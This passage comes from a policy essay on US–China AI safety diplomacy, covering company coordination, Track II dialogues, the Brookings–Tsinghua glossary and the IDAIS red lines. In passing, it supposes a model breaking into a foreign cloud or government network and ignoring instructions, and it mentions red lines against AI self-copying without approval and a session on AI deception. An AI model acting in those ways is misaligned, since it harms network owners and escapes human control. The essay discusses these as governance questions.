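Before the New York talks, Washington also floated the idea of asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to one person briefed on the plans and cited in Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Neither government's sentence on AI in the September agreement mentions this idea.

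Direct contact between companies would be fast. If an American model broke into a Chinese cloud provider, the developer's security team could tell the provider's engineers which accounts to close while the two governments were still drafting messages. But the companies compete, and each would suspect the other of looking for secrets. American lawyers would want to know whether export controls allowed the conversation. And if the model had entered a government network, Chinese officials would still want to hear from the US government.

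It would be safer for companies to advise their own governments' delegations. Before a meeting, an engineer could explain to officials why a model had ignored an instruction, and the officials would decide what to tell the other side. The Asia Society wants any agreement to include a way for the laboratories, CAISSI, CnAISDA and the Frontier Model Forum to contribute. The Energy Department's work with Anthropic is a useful precedent because the method they developed together is reaching other companies while the tests behind it stay secret.

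Companies shouldn't be the only source of technical advice, because they have an interest in how officials define an accident and may prefer a rule that burdens their rivals. Chinese officials are already suspicious of American companies. In September the foreign ministry pushed back against their calls to slow AI development and warned against "fear-mongering", as Curi and Caputo reported. Beijing also tends to see American laboratories that work closely with the government as part of the US national security system, so including their engineers could make the talks look more political to the Chinese side.

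Clayton's task force is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The FTC's role could help because the commission enforces competition law, and rival companies may want its assurance before they coordinate on safety.

### What the unofficial talks have produced

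Researchers kept talking about AI during the years when officials mostly did not. The longest-running Track II dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, began in October 2019. It has held twelve rounds, with nearly 40 experts in its delegations, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li.

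Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It gives American and Chinese definitions side by side, so readers can see where the two countries use the same word differently. Li considers its definition of "frontier model" more precise than either government's. In July, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the first official talks to try to agree on basic terms like "frontier model", but the agreement the governments published in September did not define any.

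The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. The Safe AI Forum, which organises them, has held five sessions since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The scientists have no power to stop a company that crosses one. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, attended a session in Shanghai in July 2025 on AI systems that deceive people.

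Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, works between the two research communities throughout the year. It has written papers with the Carnegie Endowment on international AI safety, and in July 2025 published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with the Shanghai AI Lab. Laboratories can use such a framework to decide what to test for, so it has more immediate practical use than a joint statement.

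### Why these talks survived

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued through the pandemic and changes of president, while many other informal contacts between the two countries stopped. It survived partly because its funding came from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation rather than from either government. China Focus contrasts the dialogue with climate cooperation, which relied on senior politicians and shrank when they withdrew their support.

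Li also credits shared risks, friendships between researchers who once worked together, and the lack of an established international scientific body for AI like the one for climate change. These reasons are plausible, but the talks may also have survived because they required little of either government. Neither had to change its policies to accommodate a glossary, for example. The Chinese participants are also less independent than the funding suggests, since many work at public universities or institutes with government ties. Beijing could probably stop them from attending.

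### Influence on official positions

There is little public evidence that these talks changed either government's position. The most obvious possible example is the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, made after Brookings and Tsinghua experts had been discussing AI and international security for five years, but according to MacCarthy and Schonander, both governments already favoured the policy for their own reasons. The talks may have helped each side learn that the other agreed, though no published record seems to show this.

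The evidence from inside China is slightly stronger. Concordia AI was the official AI governance adviser to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the Chinese government released its plan for global AI governance. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a new risk framework that covers loss of control and misuse of AI for weapons, two subjects close to the scientists' red lines. The committee could have included these subjects for other reasons, so the overlap doesn't show who influenced whom.

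In the United States, the researchers who attend these talks and the analysts who advise Congress on competition with China mostly work in separate circles and have different funders. China Focus finds no way to pass the glossary's definitions to the American standards institute that oversees CAISI. The Asia Society says American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international conferences they both attended. American officials also have little to gain from bringing Chinese ideas to an administration that rejects global governance of AI.

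Chinese researchers are often closer to their government than American researchers are to theirs, so their advice may be more likely to reach officials. But this closeness also makes Americans wonder whether a Chinese co-author is offering a personal view or repeating the state's. Li suggests that Chinese institutions publish their methods and allow outside review. This would help more with technical findings than with political ones.

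Li also wants each country's standards body to appoint someone to follow the unofficial talks. This would take few resources and would give the glossary a route into official documents. A Track 1.5 meeting could go a little further, because CAISSI staff and Chinese officials could discuss the definitions themselves and report any disagreements to their countries' negotiators.

During an incident, an American researcher might reach a friend at Tsinghua within minutes, and the friend might believe that a break-in was an accident. But the friend could not order Chinese cyber forces to wait, and might take a personal risk by passing on a message from an American company. Chinese officials who received the message would still need to confirm it with Washington.
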